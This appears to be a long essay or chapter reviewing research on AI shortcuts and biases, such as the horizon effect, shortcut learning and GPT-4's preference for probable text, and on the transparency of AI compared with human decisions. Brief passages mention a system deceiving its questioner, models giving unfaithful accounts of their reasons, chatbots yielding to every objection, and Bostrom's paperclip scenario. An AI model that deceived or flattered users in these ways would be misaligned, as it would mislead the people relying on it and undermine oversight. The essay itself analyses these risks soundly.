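Google Flu Trends estimated the spread of flu from people's internet searches, and after a good start it began to predict far too many cases. Pedersen and Johansen explain in *Behavioural Artificial Intelligence* that the system could not tell searches by people with flu from searches by worried people who only had a cold. In a 2022 study, Gigerenzer and his colleagues found that a rule that repeated the latest known figure made better predictions.

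Fabi and Hagendorff want developers to build some human biases into machines, but only for uncertain and changing conditions. They expect no benefit for fixed classification tasks with plenty of computing power. Talboy and Fuller (2023) reject the idea in *Challenging the appearance of machine intelligence*. They point out that a doctor who ignores base rates may misdiagnose a patient and give harmful treatment. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because doctors can often look up how common a disease is, and ignoring a known, stable number has no advantage. Gigerenzer's argument is strongest when the past is a poor guide to the future.

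### Shortcuts that programmers write

A machine heuristic is a shortcut a system uses that works often but not always. (The communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar instead uses the term for a user's assumption that machines are objective.) Programmers write some of these shortcuts themselves. A simple chess program might score a position by counting 1 for each pawn, 3 for a bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for the queen. The programmer also limits how many moves ahead the program searches.

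The depth limit causes the error of giving away a pawn to put off losing a bishop. Suppose the limit is four turns, counting both players' turns, and the opponent needs two of her turns to trap and capture the bishop. If the program makes a quiet move, the bishop falls on the fourth turn and the score is −3. If the program offers a pawn that the opponent has to take at once, she captures the pawn on the second turn and the bishop on the sixth. The search stops at the fourth turn, so it scores this line −1, and the program gives up the pawn. It then loses the bishop anyway, for a total of −4.

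Hans Berliner, who wrote chess programs, named this the horizon effect in the 1970s. An observer who knows the depth limit can set up positions that cause it. A programmer can make it less common by extending the search past the limit while a capture is pending, but a slower threat may still lie beyond the new limit.

### Shortcuts that come from training

Systems also learn shortcuts that no programmer chose. Suppose 95 out of 100 training photographs of wolves contain snow, but only 5 out of 100 photographs of dogs do. A classifier that checked only for snow would label 95 per cent of these photographs correctly. It would score about the same on new photographs from the same source, so the developer would have no reason to suspect that it labels every dog in snow as a wolf.

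Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin created this fault on purpose in 2016. They trained a classifier on photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, and it learned to detect snow. Robert Geirhos and colleagues later used the term "shortcut learning" for rules like this, which do well on standard tests but fail when conditions change.

Texture can be a shortcut too. In 2019 Geirhos and colleagues made images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. When people named either the shape or the texture, they named the shape 96 per cent of the time. For ResNet-50, a widely used network, the figure was 22 per cent. Training the same kind of network on images with repainted textures raised the figure to 81 per cent. In 2023 a Google team reported 87 per cent for a much larger network.

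A preference for texture is therefore not a fixed property of neural networks. It is also hard to notice, because shape and texture agree in ordinary photographs, so a network that relies on either will usually be right. Geirhos and colleagues had to make unnatural images to find out which one a network used.

### A preference for probable text

*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) looks for the shortcuts of language models by considering how developers train them. A model trained to predict the next word of internet text should do better when the correct answer is a common piece of text, even in tasks where its frequency should not matter.

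One of their tests used a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "cat" becomes "png". Decoding a message means shifting every letter back by the same number of places, whatever the message says. Some messages were ordinary sentences, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" The researchers made improbable ones by swapping in unlikely words and shuffling the result, such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of the ordinary sentences correctly and 13 per cent of the improbable ones.

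They found similar differences in other tasks. The figures are GPT-4's accuracy in 2023.

| Task | Compared conditions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift cipher | Probable or improbable answer | 51% or 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | Probable or improbable answer | 97% or 53% |
| Encode a message with a shift of 13 | Probable or improbable input | 21% or 11% |
| Translate into Pig Latin | Common or rare version of the rules | 42% or 23% |

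GPT-4 also did better on tasks that are common on the internet. People in online forums hide spoilers by shifting each letter 13 places, so a shift of 13 appears over 100 times as often as a shift of 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a shift of 13, but when the same sentence was shifted by 12, it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." It could also multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but when asked to multiply by 7/5 and add 31, it gave 457.6 instead of 490.2.

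McCoy and colleagues explain the effect of probable answers with Bayes's rule. The probability of a message, given the coded text, is proportional to

P(coded text | message) × P(message)

Suppose a model has an imperfect grasp of the cipher and assigns the coded text a probability of 0.9 given the correct message and 0.1 given a wrong one. If the wrong message is 20 times as common in ordinary text, multiplying each probability by the message's relative frequency gives 0.9 for the correct message and 2 for the wrong one, so the correct message gets a probability of only 31 per cent. If the model knew the cipher perfectly, the two probabilities would be 1 and 0, and it would not matter how common each message was. McCoy and colleagues claim only that models' behaviour should resemble the results of this calculation, not that models carry it out.

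In the problem about engineers and lawyers, Tversky and Kahneman's participants gave the base rates too little weight. GPT-4 seems to have made almost the reverse mistake, relying on base rates in a task where they are irrelevant. Favouring common sentences is sensible when the decoding is uncertain, and people do much the same when they guess a smudged word from its context, but the strategy fails on messages that are deliberately strange.

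Step-by-step reasoning reduces the problem. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) reports that GPT-4 decoded nothing correctly at most shifts when it had to answer directly, but averaged 32 per cent accuracy when the prompt demonstrated the steps. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) then tested a preview version of o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model. It was much better than the older models overall, but its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47 per cent for the least probable answers to 92 per cent for the most probable.

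At first, o1 seemed to do equally well on common and rare tasks. It sorted words into reverse alphabetical order about as accurately as into normal order. When the researchers made the task harder by using only words that began with "i", reverse order was clearly more difficult. In another task, o1 formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100 per cent accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9 per cent, but it wrote a far longer chain of thought for the second letters. Newer models may well get nearly all of these questions right, but one task can be harder for a model than another even when it scores almost perfectly on both.

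### Biases copied from people, and others

Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they might pick up human biases. Talboy and Fuller gave classic psychology problems to ChatGPT-3.5 and Google's Bard in March and August 2023, and to GPT-4 in August. Like people, all three judged that Steve, a shy and tidy man, was most likely a librarian. In a question about births at two hospitals, ChatGPT-3.5 and Bard wrongly chose the larger hospital, while GPT-4 correctly chose the smaller. ChatGPT-3.5 solved a problem about mammograms in March but not in August, and Bard did the opposite.

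These results are weak evidence that the systems share human shortcuts. Each prompt began by asking the model to imagine that it was a human without reference materials, and a model that did this well would make human mistakes. Most of the students who got the hospital question wrong thought the two hospitals would be about the same, rather than choosing the larger one. Talboy and Fuller also treat all the jobs on Steve's list as equally likely, although Tversky and Kahneman's point was that farmers far outnumber librarians. Their test of anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number on an estimate, used only the number 95, but detecting anchoring requires comparing estimates made after a high number with estimates made after a low one.

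Later studies had better controls. Tremblay, Marois and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Minds*, describe a study by Nguyen in which GPT-4, Claude and other models made financial forecasts after seeing either high or low values. The forecasts differed significantly, and telling the models to avoid the effect did little to reduce it. Simon Malberg and colleagues (2025) ran 30,000 tests for 30 biases on 20 language models and found each bias in at least some of the models.

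Language models giving moral advice can share a human bias and also have one that people lack. Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder (2025) gave 22 dilemmas to several models and to 285 people chosen to represent the United States population. In dilemmas that set a moral rule against the greater good, people tend to prefer doing nothing to doing something harmful, which psychologists call omission bias. The models showed this bias more strongly. In a second study, with 474 people, most of the models, but not the human participants, also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded. Such a model might answer "no" to both "Should I report him?" and "Should I keep quiet?"

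Models' omission bias resembles the human one, but it may not have been copied from human writing. Cheung and colleagues compared models before and after the extra training that turns them into chatbots, and concluded that both omission bias and the preference for "no" probably came from that training. Itay Itzhak and colleagues (2025) studied more than 30 other biases by swapping the chatbot training data between models. Models that shared their original training had more similar biases than models that shared only the chatbot data, which suggests that the original training shaped these biases more. The two studies covered different biases, so both conclusions could be right.

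Models can also avoid a human error for the wrong reason. In a well-known problem, people read about Linda, a politically active woman, and many judge that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Tremblay and colleagues report that GPT-4 answered correctly, but its performance dropped significantly when researchers changed the name to Bob and kept the logic the same. The name should make no difference to someone who understands the rule. GPT-4 had probably seen the original problem many times in training.

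Requests for random numbers also expose biases in both people and models. People expect chance to look irregular, so they think a coin is more likely to land H-T-H-T-T-H than H-H-H-T-T-T, although the two sequences are equally likely. The 2025 study *Deterministic or probabilistic?* describes a different problem in models, including DeepSeek-R1. In its chain of thought, DeepSeek-R1 proposed various ways to pick a number, such as using the current date (about 30 per cent of cases) or the digits of π (about 10 per cent). In a handful of cases the model described more unusual methods, but it always ended up with the same few values.

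### Errors that many systems share

Tremblay and colleagues reviewed 363 articles and argue that human and artificial cognition are much more alike than people think. In their view, both rely on statistical patterns and approximation, and both are prone to biases and false memories. The evidence on anchoring supports them. But they set out to argue for similarity and chose the articles for a narrative review, so the number of articles does not measure how strong the case is. Some of their parallels are also very general. They compare altered images that fool a network with optical illusions that fool people, but acknowledge that only the outcomes are similar, not the mechanisms.

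McCoy and colleagues have the opposite worry. They argue that tests designed for people mostly reveal what models share with people and miss the weaknesses that only models have. Few psychologists, for example, would think to check whether a person who can undo a shift of 13 can also undo a shift of 12. Someone who expects a language model to make human errors will often correctly predict its answer about Steve the librarian, but will be surprised by how changing Linda's name to Bob affects its answers.

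Tremblay and colleagues themselves point out that people's mistakes vary from person to person and get worse with tiredness and stress, while AI systems tend to make the same mistakes as one another. Suppose each doctor has a 5 per cent chance of missing a certain sign of disease, independently of other doctors. Two doctors will both miss it only 0.25 per cent of the time. If two clinics use the same program, and it misses the sign in 5 per cent of patients, both clinics will miss it in the same patients, so a second opinion does not help.

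Using a different program may help less than expected. Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025) compared the errors of more than 350 language models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. The errors of larger and more accurate models were highly correlated, even when different companies had built them. People's errors are not fully independent either, since a cognitive bias is by definition an error that many people make in the same direction.

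An observer can anticipate errors better when she knows more about their source. Psychologists have documented the common human biases, and a programmer can find a chess program's depth limit in its code. Errors from learned shortcuts are often easiest to anticipate from how the model was trained. McCoy and colleagues predicted from the training task alone that models would have trouble when the correct answer was rare. A user can therefore check a model's work more carefully when the correct answer would look odd. But to predict that an image classifier would rely on snow, she would have needed to see its training photographs.

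### AI systems as participants in experiments

Experiments are an obvious way to look for a shortcut that nobody wrote down. Pedersen and Johansen argue that researchers should study AI systems as psychologists study people. In their account, a simple machine follows fixed instructions, so people can see and understand what it does with its data. A learning machine changes how it works in response to data, which makes it opaque. Human thinking is also opaque, but Tversky and Kahneman learned a good deal about it by experiment.

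Pedersen and Johansen would use a group of AI systems as participants. Researchers would assign them at random to two conditions that differ in one respect, then compare the average results. If they found a bias, they would check whether systems from some companies showed it more than others. They could also form a group from a single system by training copies of it on different data or with different settings, or follow one system over time.

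They draw too sharp a line between simple machines and machines that learn. They concede in a footnote that simple code can be hard to follow, such as when a program runs several processes at once. People had trouble understanding MYCIN and XCON, which did not learn, while a perceptron with two learned weights is easy to understand. Many networks also stop changing after training, so a user may find a system opaque even though its weights are fixed. These objections don't weaken the case for experiments. Thimbleby, for example, found undocumented rules in a calculator by pressing keys and noting the results.

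Machines are in some ways better study participants than people. A researcher can ask a model the same question a thousand times, clear the conversation each time, and change a single word. But a thousand answers from one model are more like a thousand answers from one person than a survey of a thousand people. The company that runs the model may also replace it during the study, which could be why some of Talboy and Fuller's results changed between March and August.

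Experiments like these can show that something in the input affects the output. If a classifier changes its answer from "dog" to "wolf" when a researcher replaces the grass in a photograph with snow, the background affects its answer. Such experiments can also rule out an explanation. Changing the name in the Linda problem affected GPT-4's answers, so GPT-4 was not reliably applying the rule of probability.

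Identifying the process inside the system is harder, because different processes can produce the same behaviour. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 writes longer chains of thought about sentences that people find hard to process, but these sentences may be hard for it for a different reason. A model and people can also get similar scores while behaving differently. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (2025) describes a game about combining elements in which DeepSeek-R1 did nearly as well as people but tried more new combinations that failed. Psychologists also have difficulty identifying the processes behind people's judgements. Gigerenzer complained that "representativeness" is too vague to specify how anyone reaches a judgement.

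To decide between two proposed processes, an experimenter needs an input for which the two would produce different outputs. McCoy and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why o1 did better with probable answers. It might favour common text as it writes each step, or it might consider several chains of thought and prefer those that lead to a common answer. Both explanations fit the accuracy figures and the extra length of the reasoning on difficult questions. OpenAI showed users the length of o1's chain of thought but not its text, so the researchers could not check it for further evidence.

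## Whether people are easier to understand than machines

Psychologists have studied human judgement for decades and still disagree about how it works, but patients and defendants seldom reject a decision by a doctor or a judge for that reason. People are less tolerant of machines. *The Human Black-Box* (Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner, 2022) describes the case of Eric Loomis, who pleaded guilty in 2013 to driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. A Wisconsin court sentenced him to six years, partly because a computer program rated him as likely to reoffend. Loomis appealed, arguing that he could not find out how the program had rated him because it was a trade secret. The company could have answered his complaint by publishing the program, but a judge who had formed the same opinion unaided could not have shown him how her brain produced it.

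### The double-standard argument

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that people often hold machines to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. The philosopher Scott Hill restates their case in three steps (Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*):

1. Opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as people who make decisions.
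2. If that is so, it is a mistake to worry that these systems should be more transparent.
3. It is therefore a mistake to worry about this.

Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject one of the first two steps. But Hill's version is blunter than the original. Zerilli and colleagues support some kind of right to an explanation of automated decisions. They would also probably accept a higher standard for machines if AI became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people.

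Zerilli and colleagues object to the demand that a machine's users or overseers be able to inspect its internal workings. A judge explains a sentence by citing the relevant facts and how much weight she gave them, and nobody asks about her neurons. They want similar explanations from AI systems, at the level of Dennett's intentional stance. In one of their examples, a car insurer tells a driver that she would have qualified for the cheapest rate if she had done no more than 10 per cent of her driving at night. They criticise a House of Lords committee for recommending in 2018 that the use of AI systems in decisions that substantially affect people's lives be delayed if the systems could not fully explain those decisions.

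### What people know about their own choices

The evidence that people are opaque comes largely from experiments in which they misreport why they chose something. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study, disguised as a consumer survey, in which 52 shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left pair. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, no participant mentioned position, and nearly all denied that it had affected their choice. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people usually explain a choice by working out what would plausibly have caused it. Such explanations can still be correct, especially when the real cause is obvious.

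The stocking study is weaker evidence than it first appears. *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects* lists several later studies in which people preferred items in the middle. The effect of position is also visible only across the whole group, not in any one shopper's choice. About a quarter of the shoppers would have chosen the right-most pair if position had no effect, so some of those who denied its influence may have been right about themselves. A shopper who wrongly said her pair was better made may still have chosen it because she believed that.

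Experiments on "choice blindness" avoid this difficulty because the researchers know what each person chose. In a 2005 study by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues, 120 people picked the more attractive face in each of 15 pairs of photographs. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed 13 per cent of the swaps at the time. The figure was no more than about 26 per cent even when it included people who later said they had suspected something. One participant said he had chosen the photograph because he liked earrings, although the woman he had actually chosen wore none.

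A preference for earrings cannot have caused that choice, so a sincere explanation can be unrelated to the decision it is supposed to explain. However, little depends on which of two faces a person prefers, and people might know more about decisions they have thought through, so Zerilli and colleagues also cite research on courts. One review found that prejudicial publicity affects judges and jurors similarly, even though most of them try hard to be impartial. A judge may also decide which outcome is fair and then search for a precedent to support it, in which case her written reasons do not describe how she decided.

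Zerilli and colleagues doubt that committees solve the problem, even though their members have to justify their views to one another. They cite a 1978 experiment by Ellen Langer and colleagues in which someone asked to go ahead of other people at a photocopier. People agreed more often when the request included a reason, even one as empty as "because I have to make copies". But the empty reason helped only when the favour was small (5 copies rather than 20), so the experiment is poor evidence about committees that make important decisions.

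### Reasons that people have to live up to

People can misreport their reasons and still be easier to understand than machines. Someone trying to understand a judge has a mind like the judge's, with similar senses, emotions and needs. That person can also ask the judge questions, and other people will expect the judge's later decisions to be consistent with the answers.

Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, bases his reply to Zerilli and colleagues on this expectation. In his view, a person who gives a reason is partly making a commitment. Suppose a recruiter rejects an applicant and says he lacks experience. If she then hires someone with no more experience, her colleagues will probably accuse her of inconsistency. To avoid this, she may start giving experience more weight, even if it had little to do with her first decision. An explanation that was inaccurate when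 she gave it can therefore become a better guide to her later decisions.

Follow-up studies of choice blindness support this. When participants saw the same faces again, they tended to choose the one they had been tricked into defending. In a 2018 study, Thomas Strandberg and colleagues showed people the opposite of their real opinion on a political question as if it were the answer they had given. Many did not notice, and the change in their opinions lasted at least a week, especially among those who had given reasons for the false answer.

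Peters contrasts this with a common arrangement in which one program makes a decision and a second program explains it. The second program might change the input slightly many times, record how the output changes, and fit a simple formula to the results. Suppose the first program uses ethnicity to predict which prisoners will reoffend. If ethnicity and age are correlated in the records, the second program might report that the prediction depends on age. That explanation will be wrong about the next prisoner too, because nothing in the second program makes the first one use age. A human official who cited age would feel some pressure to use it in later decisions.

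This does not help the person whose case has already been decided. If the recruiter rejected the first applicant because of his accent, he will not learn this from her later efforts to be consistent. Others seldom accuse people of inconsistency, and Peters also infers from this that people's stated reasons are fairly reliable. But colleagues may not notice an inconsistency, or may be too polite to mention it. Peters acknowledges that he knows of no experiment comparing how well human and AI explanations predict later decisions.

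His contrast is also less sharp for language models. When a chatbot gives a reason, the text stays in the conversation and can affect its next answer, much as a person's stated reason can affect her next decision. But the effect normally ends with the conversation. If the recruiter asks the same model about another applicant in a new conversation, it may have no record of the reason it gave about the first applicant.

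### Whether algorithms should meet a higher standard

Even if people and AI systems were equally transparent, it might still be reasonable to ask more of the systems. Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021) give two arguments for this in *Algorithmic and human decision making*. One starts from Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max that crashed in 2018, killing 189 people. A faulty sensor sent the wrong angle for the aircraft, and a program responded by pushing the nose down. One could say that the program believed the aircraft was climbing and decided to correct it. This is accurate, but it leaves out the design's heavy reliance on one sensor, which an engineer needs to know about to prevent another crash.

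Günther and Kasirzadeh accept that people's behaviour sometimes needs the same kind of explanation. If a neurological disorder makes a man shout obscenities, the disorder explains his behaviour better than a supposed wish to insult people. But doctors usually cannot trace a decision to the brain's wiring, and cannot easily change that wiring, whereas engineers can examine and change a program and are responsible for its design. Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that, by default, engineers should make programs more transparent than people wherever they reasonably can. The argument is strongest for programs that people wrote, like the one on the aircraft, and weaker for large neural networks, whose weights engineers can change but seldom interpret.

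Their other argument concerns systems that have no reasons anyone can put into words. They imagine a network that looks for dogs in pictures, using 1,200 numbers that represent the colours of pixels. One quantity that helps determine its answer is

*x*₁⁷ × (1/*x*₂³) × *x*₄ × ∛*x*₅

A researcher might find that changing the second pixel to blue changes the network's answer from "no dog" to "dog", but the same change might do nothing in the next picture. No ordinary concept corresponds to this effect. An explanation like the insurer's works because drivers know what night driving is. Günther and Kasirzadeh think people can explain only the network's design.

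However, the formula already describes that part of the design exactly, without explaining why a picture counts as a picture of a dog. If no such reason exists, demanding more transparency will not help. The argument seems to support keeping such systems out of important decisions, which is close to what the House of Lords committee recommended. It may apply to fewer systems as specialists get better at finding recognisable concepts in networks.

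Hill grants that AI may be as transparent as people but thinks its opacity is more dangerous. Human thinking evolved slowly and is much the same from one person to another, whereas AI systems change quickly, learn from very different data and have different goals. In an extreme example he takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, an AI system fulfils its instructions by turning the universe into paper clips. No human official would do that, however poorly she understood her own motives. Hill also has the more ordinary worry that a program might find new ways to discriminate, which would be harder to detect than the fairly predictable ways people do.

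He probably exaggerates the contrast. A network with fixed weights may treat applicants more consistently than a tired loan officer, and models from different companies often make the same mistakes. People's hidden motives have also caused plenty of harm. But people have had far longer to learn how other people go wrong than how machines do. A bank manager knows that a loan officer may favour well-dressed applicants. She would be much less likely to check whether a program's decisions depend on the number of digits in an account number.

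Zerilli and colleagues could accept much of this. They think the standard of transparency should depend on what is at stake, whoever makes the decision. If unfamiliar systems are more likely to cause serious harm, this rule already requires closer scrutiny of them. Hill says he would be just as wary of a new kind of human whose thinking was equally strange. They therefore disagree mainly about how dangerous AI systems are, and they cannot settle that by comparing brains and networks in general or by arguing about fairness to machines.

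Zerilli and colleagues use the same rule to answer the objection that a single program may decide millions of cases. A supreme court's rulings also bind a whole country, so both deserve a high standard. They are less convincing about accountability. People who make bad decisions may lose their jobs or go to prison, and they say machines need no such threat because nothing tempts machines to behave badly. But the threat also gives people a reason to check their work, and the companies that build and sell the machines can be tempted to behave badly too.

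Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026) think the debate focuses too much on transparency. In *All you need is…. justification*, they argue that an algorithm should help people understand why its decision is correct, which they call justifiability. Longhand addition justifies a calculator's answer in this sense, but a rejected loan applicant may need more than a justification. The bank might be able to justify the refusal under its rules even if the program actually refused her because of her ethnicity.

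### The feeling of understanding a judge

Bonezzi and colleagues tested whether people overestimate their understanding of human decisions more than their understanding of algorithmic ones. Their method relies on an earlier finding that people often think they understand a device until they have to explain how it works. They ran three experiments, each with about 400 online participants, who read about either a person or an algorithm making a decision. Each experiment used a different task: judging whether a prisoner would reoffend, assessing job applicants from video interviews, or diagnosing osteoarthritis from MRI scans.

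Participants rated how well they understood the decision process on a scale from 1 to 7. Half gave this rating straight away. The other half first had to explain the process in detail, writing "GAP" wherever they did not know something. The table shows the average ratings.

| Decision-maker | Rating without explaining first | Rating after explaining | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 5.35 | 3.22 | 2.13 |
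| Algorithm predicting reoffending | 3.96 | 3.03 | 0.93 |
| Recruiter | 5.92 | 3.74 | 2.18 |
| Algorithm assessing interviews | 4.15 | 2.94 | 1.21 |
| Radiologist | 4.69 | 2.94 | 1.75 |
| Algorithm reading scans | 3.17 | 2.61 | 0.56 |

People felt they understood the human decision-makers much better until they tried to explain them. Explaining lowered ratings of understanding by about one point more for people than for algorithms. The effect is consistent but small by the usual statistical measure, a partial eta squared of 0.02 or 0.03.

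Bonezzi and colleagues think the illusion arises partly because people imagine how they would make the decision themselves and assume others do the same. They tested this with another 400 participants, telling some that ordinary people find it easy to judge whether a prisoner will reoffend and others that it is very difficult. Participants rated their understanding of the decision process before and after explaining it. Among those who heard it was easy, ratings fell by 1.38 for the judge and 0.72 for the algorithm. Among those who heard it was difficult, ratings fell by 0.48 for the judge and 0.91 for the algorithm, but the difference between these two drops was not statistically significant. Making people more confident in their own judgement therefore increased the illusion about the judge but not about the algorithm.

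In another experiment, also with 400 people, some participants first wrote about how they differed from the radiologist or the algorithm. This reduced the fall in ratings for the radiologist from 1.06 to 0.36 points but had no significant effect on the fall for the algorithm.

A machine may therefore seem mysterious partly because people compare it with a judge they only think they understand, but the machine is still just as opaque. Participants rated their understanding of algorithms low even before they had to explain anything, and those ratings may have been about right. The experiments also measured how well people felt they understood, not whether their explanations or predictions were correct. Someone who imagines herself in the judge's place may predict his decisions fairly well without being able to explain them, but she has no equally good way to imagine being an algorithm.

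The participants also knew nothing about how the particular judge or algorithm worked, so the results may not apply to people who have used a system for months. Bonezzi and colleagues suggest that demanding more transparency from algorithms may harm society when the algorithms are more accurate than people. The experiments did not test accuracy, and The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, replied that the argument depends on clear evidence that algorithms are more accurate in fields such as hiring and healthcare.

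### Questioning a machine

People manage to live and work together without inspecting one another's brains. In an article for Warwick Business School, the behavioural scientist Nick Chater and the mathematician Simon Myers propose treating AI systems similarly. A user would ask a system for its reasons, ask what it would do if the facts were different, and challenge it when its answers conflict. They call this interactive explainability, and they want it to happen both during safety testing before a system's release and throughout its use.

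Chater and Myers admit that a system could pass all these checks and still be unreliable, or be trying to deceive the person questioning it. They also accept that a language model's account of its reasons may be unfaithful, as people's accounts can be, so they recommend testing what a system says instead of trusting it.

For questioning to work, a user needs to compare a system's answers with what it does. Suppose a lending system refuses an applicant and gives her income as the reason. The user could test this by resubmitting the application with a higher income and everything else the same, then with the original income and a different postcode. If only the new postcode leads to approval, the stated reason was wrong. This is better than asking the system whether a higher income would have changed the decision, because the reply might be no more reliable than the original explanation. The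 applicant herself usually cannot run the test, because the bank controls the system.

A user also needs to know whether a system changes its answers for good reasons. Chater and Myers count it in a system's favour if it corrects itself when challenged, but a chatbot that gives in to every objection would seem to do this very well. The user could find out by objecting to some answers she knows are right and some she knows are wrong. A useful system would defend the right answers and correct the wrong ones. She therefore needs to know some of the answers already, or have an independent way to check them, just as a barrister cross-examining a witness relies on documents and other testimony.

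Finally, the system has to stay the same for long enough. Chater and Myers suggest challenging it with remarks such as "but yesterday you said the opposite". That works with people because they remember what they said, or at least accept that they said it. A chatbot may have no access to yesterday's conversation, and the company may have replaced the model overnight. Users could keep their own records, and companies could tell them when a model changes. Otherwise, a user might spend weeks learning how a system tends to answer and then find that it has been replaced.

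## How well users predict what a system will do

A user who has learned how a system tends to answer should be able to predict its next answer. Experimenters call this simulatability and measure it by counting how often she predicts correctly on new inputs. But she can score well even if she misunderstands the system or knows nothing about it. Suppose a system answers 90 per cent of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, a user would answer 80 per cent correctly, and their errors are independent. If she just predicts that the system will answer as she would, she will be right 74 per cent of the time, because both are correct on 72 per cent of the questions and both are wrong on 2 per cent.

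A user deciding whether to rely on a system also has to predict whether its output will be correct. Information that helps people predict an output does not always help them notice a mistake.

### Guessing the price of an apartment

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with a total of 3,800 people. Participants estimated the sale prices of New York apartments with the help of a simple model, a weighted sum. One version of the model used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area, while another used eight features, including the distance from the subway. Some participants could see the weights, and others saw only the model's estimate. Both versions gave the same rounded estimate for typical apartments, so any difference in people's behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

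In the first experiment, people practised on ten apartments. For each of twelve more, they guessed what the model would estimate, saw its estimate, and then gave their own. People who could see the weights of the two-feature model predicted its estimates best, while those who could see the weights of the eight-feature model did worse than everyone else, including people who saw no weights.

Seeing the model's weights did not help people notice its mistakes. The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so the two extra ones raised its estimate by $700,000, far too much for such a small home. Participants who could see the weights stayed closer to this inflated estimate than those who couldn't. The same thing happened in a second experiment with prices cut to a tenth. On a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people did best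 with no model and worst with a model whose weights they could see.

The researchers suspected that the weights distracted people from the apartment itself. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they heard about the model, and those who later saw the weights corrected the model's mistakes better than participants who saw them in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, a note pointing out the odd layout almost removed the disadvantage of seeing the weights.

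A participant could tell from the weights how much the model would add for a third bathroom, but she had to know something about apartments to realise that no buyer would pay that much. The participants were members of the public with a few minutes' practice, and an estate agent might have made better use of the weights. On typical apartments, participants would have been more accurate on average if they had copied the model's estimate instead of adjusting it. Seeing a small model's weights did not make them follow it more closely.

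### Inferring one ability from another

A chatbot has no short list of weights to show its users, and it has no single task. People usually judge what it can do from a few of its answers. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call this way of drawing inferences the human generalization function. They write it as

b(x | x′, f)

which is the probability a person gives to model f answering question x correctly after seeing how it answered question x′.

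Researchers used an online survey to collect 18,972 examples of how people revise their expectations of a language model. Each participant estimated how likely an unnamed model was to answer a question correctly, saw an answer to a different question, and could then revise the estimate. For most random pairs of questions, people kept their original estimate. When they did revise it, they followed patterns consistent enough for BERT, a small language model, to learn to predict. Wrong answers changed people's beliefs more often than right ones.

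One of their examples starts with an economics question. Whenever people's income rises by $100, they save $10 of it, so what share of extra income do they spend? The answer is 90/100, or 0.9, and Llama-2 70B, a Meta model from 2023, got it right. People who saw a correct answer to this question became more confident that the model could also work out

((−8 × 1 × −1 + −5) + (−2 − −3 + 1 × −7))

Llama-2 failed an arithmetic problem whose first half comes to 8 − 5 = 3 and second half to 1 − 7 = −6, giving −3. If a person could answer economics questions, it would be reasonable to infer that they could also solve this problem, because people learn arithmetic before economics. A language model need not acquire the two in that order. In another example, the model correctly worked out which position one football player held after a series of swaps, then failed on an almost identical question about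 her teammate.

Such inferences can make a more capable model less reliable in use. Imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. A user correctly works out the first model's limits and asks it 100 arithmetic questions, all of which it gets right. After seeing the second model do multivariable calculus, she trusts it with all mathematics and asks it 100 questions each on arithmetic, single-variable calculus and multivariable calculus. It gets the single-variable questions wrong, so a third of its answers are wrong even though it is at least as good as the first model on every question.

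To look for this effect in real models, Vafa and colleagues scored how well people's confidence matched each model's results. If a person gives probability b that the model will answer a question correctly, the score is

b if the answer is right

α(1 − b) if the answer is wrong

and the researchers scale the total to lie between 0 and 1. A larger α puts more weight on wrong answers. For a user who relies on a model whenever she thinks it is more likely right than wrong, α is 1. For a user who insists on being 99 per cent sure, α is 99. With α at 1, GPT-4 had the best score of eight models, 0.569. With α at 99 it had the worst, 0.379, while the much weaker Alpaca had the best, 0.392.

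When α is 99, the score depends almost entirely on how confident people were that the model would correctly answer the questions it got wrong. They were slightly more confident in GPT-4 on such questions than in Alpaca, probably because a model that gets more answers right gives people more reason to trust it everywhere. Vafa and colleagues conclude that capable models can perform worse when the stakes are high, because people rely on them too readily. The evidence for this is thin. The scores are very close, and GPT-4's smaller total number of mistakes barely affects its score. The researchers also used BERT to estimate people's beliefs, and the survey participants did not know which model they were judging.

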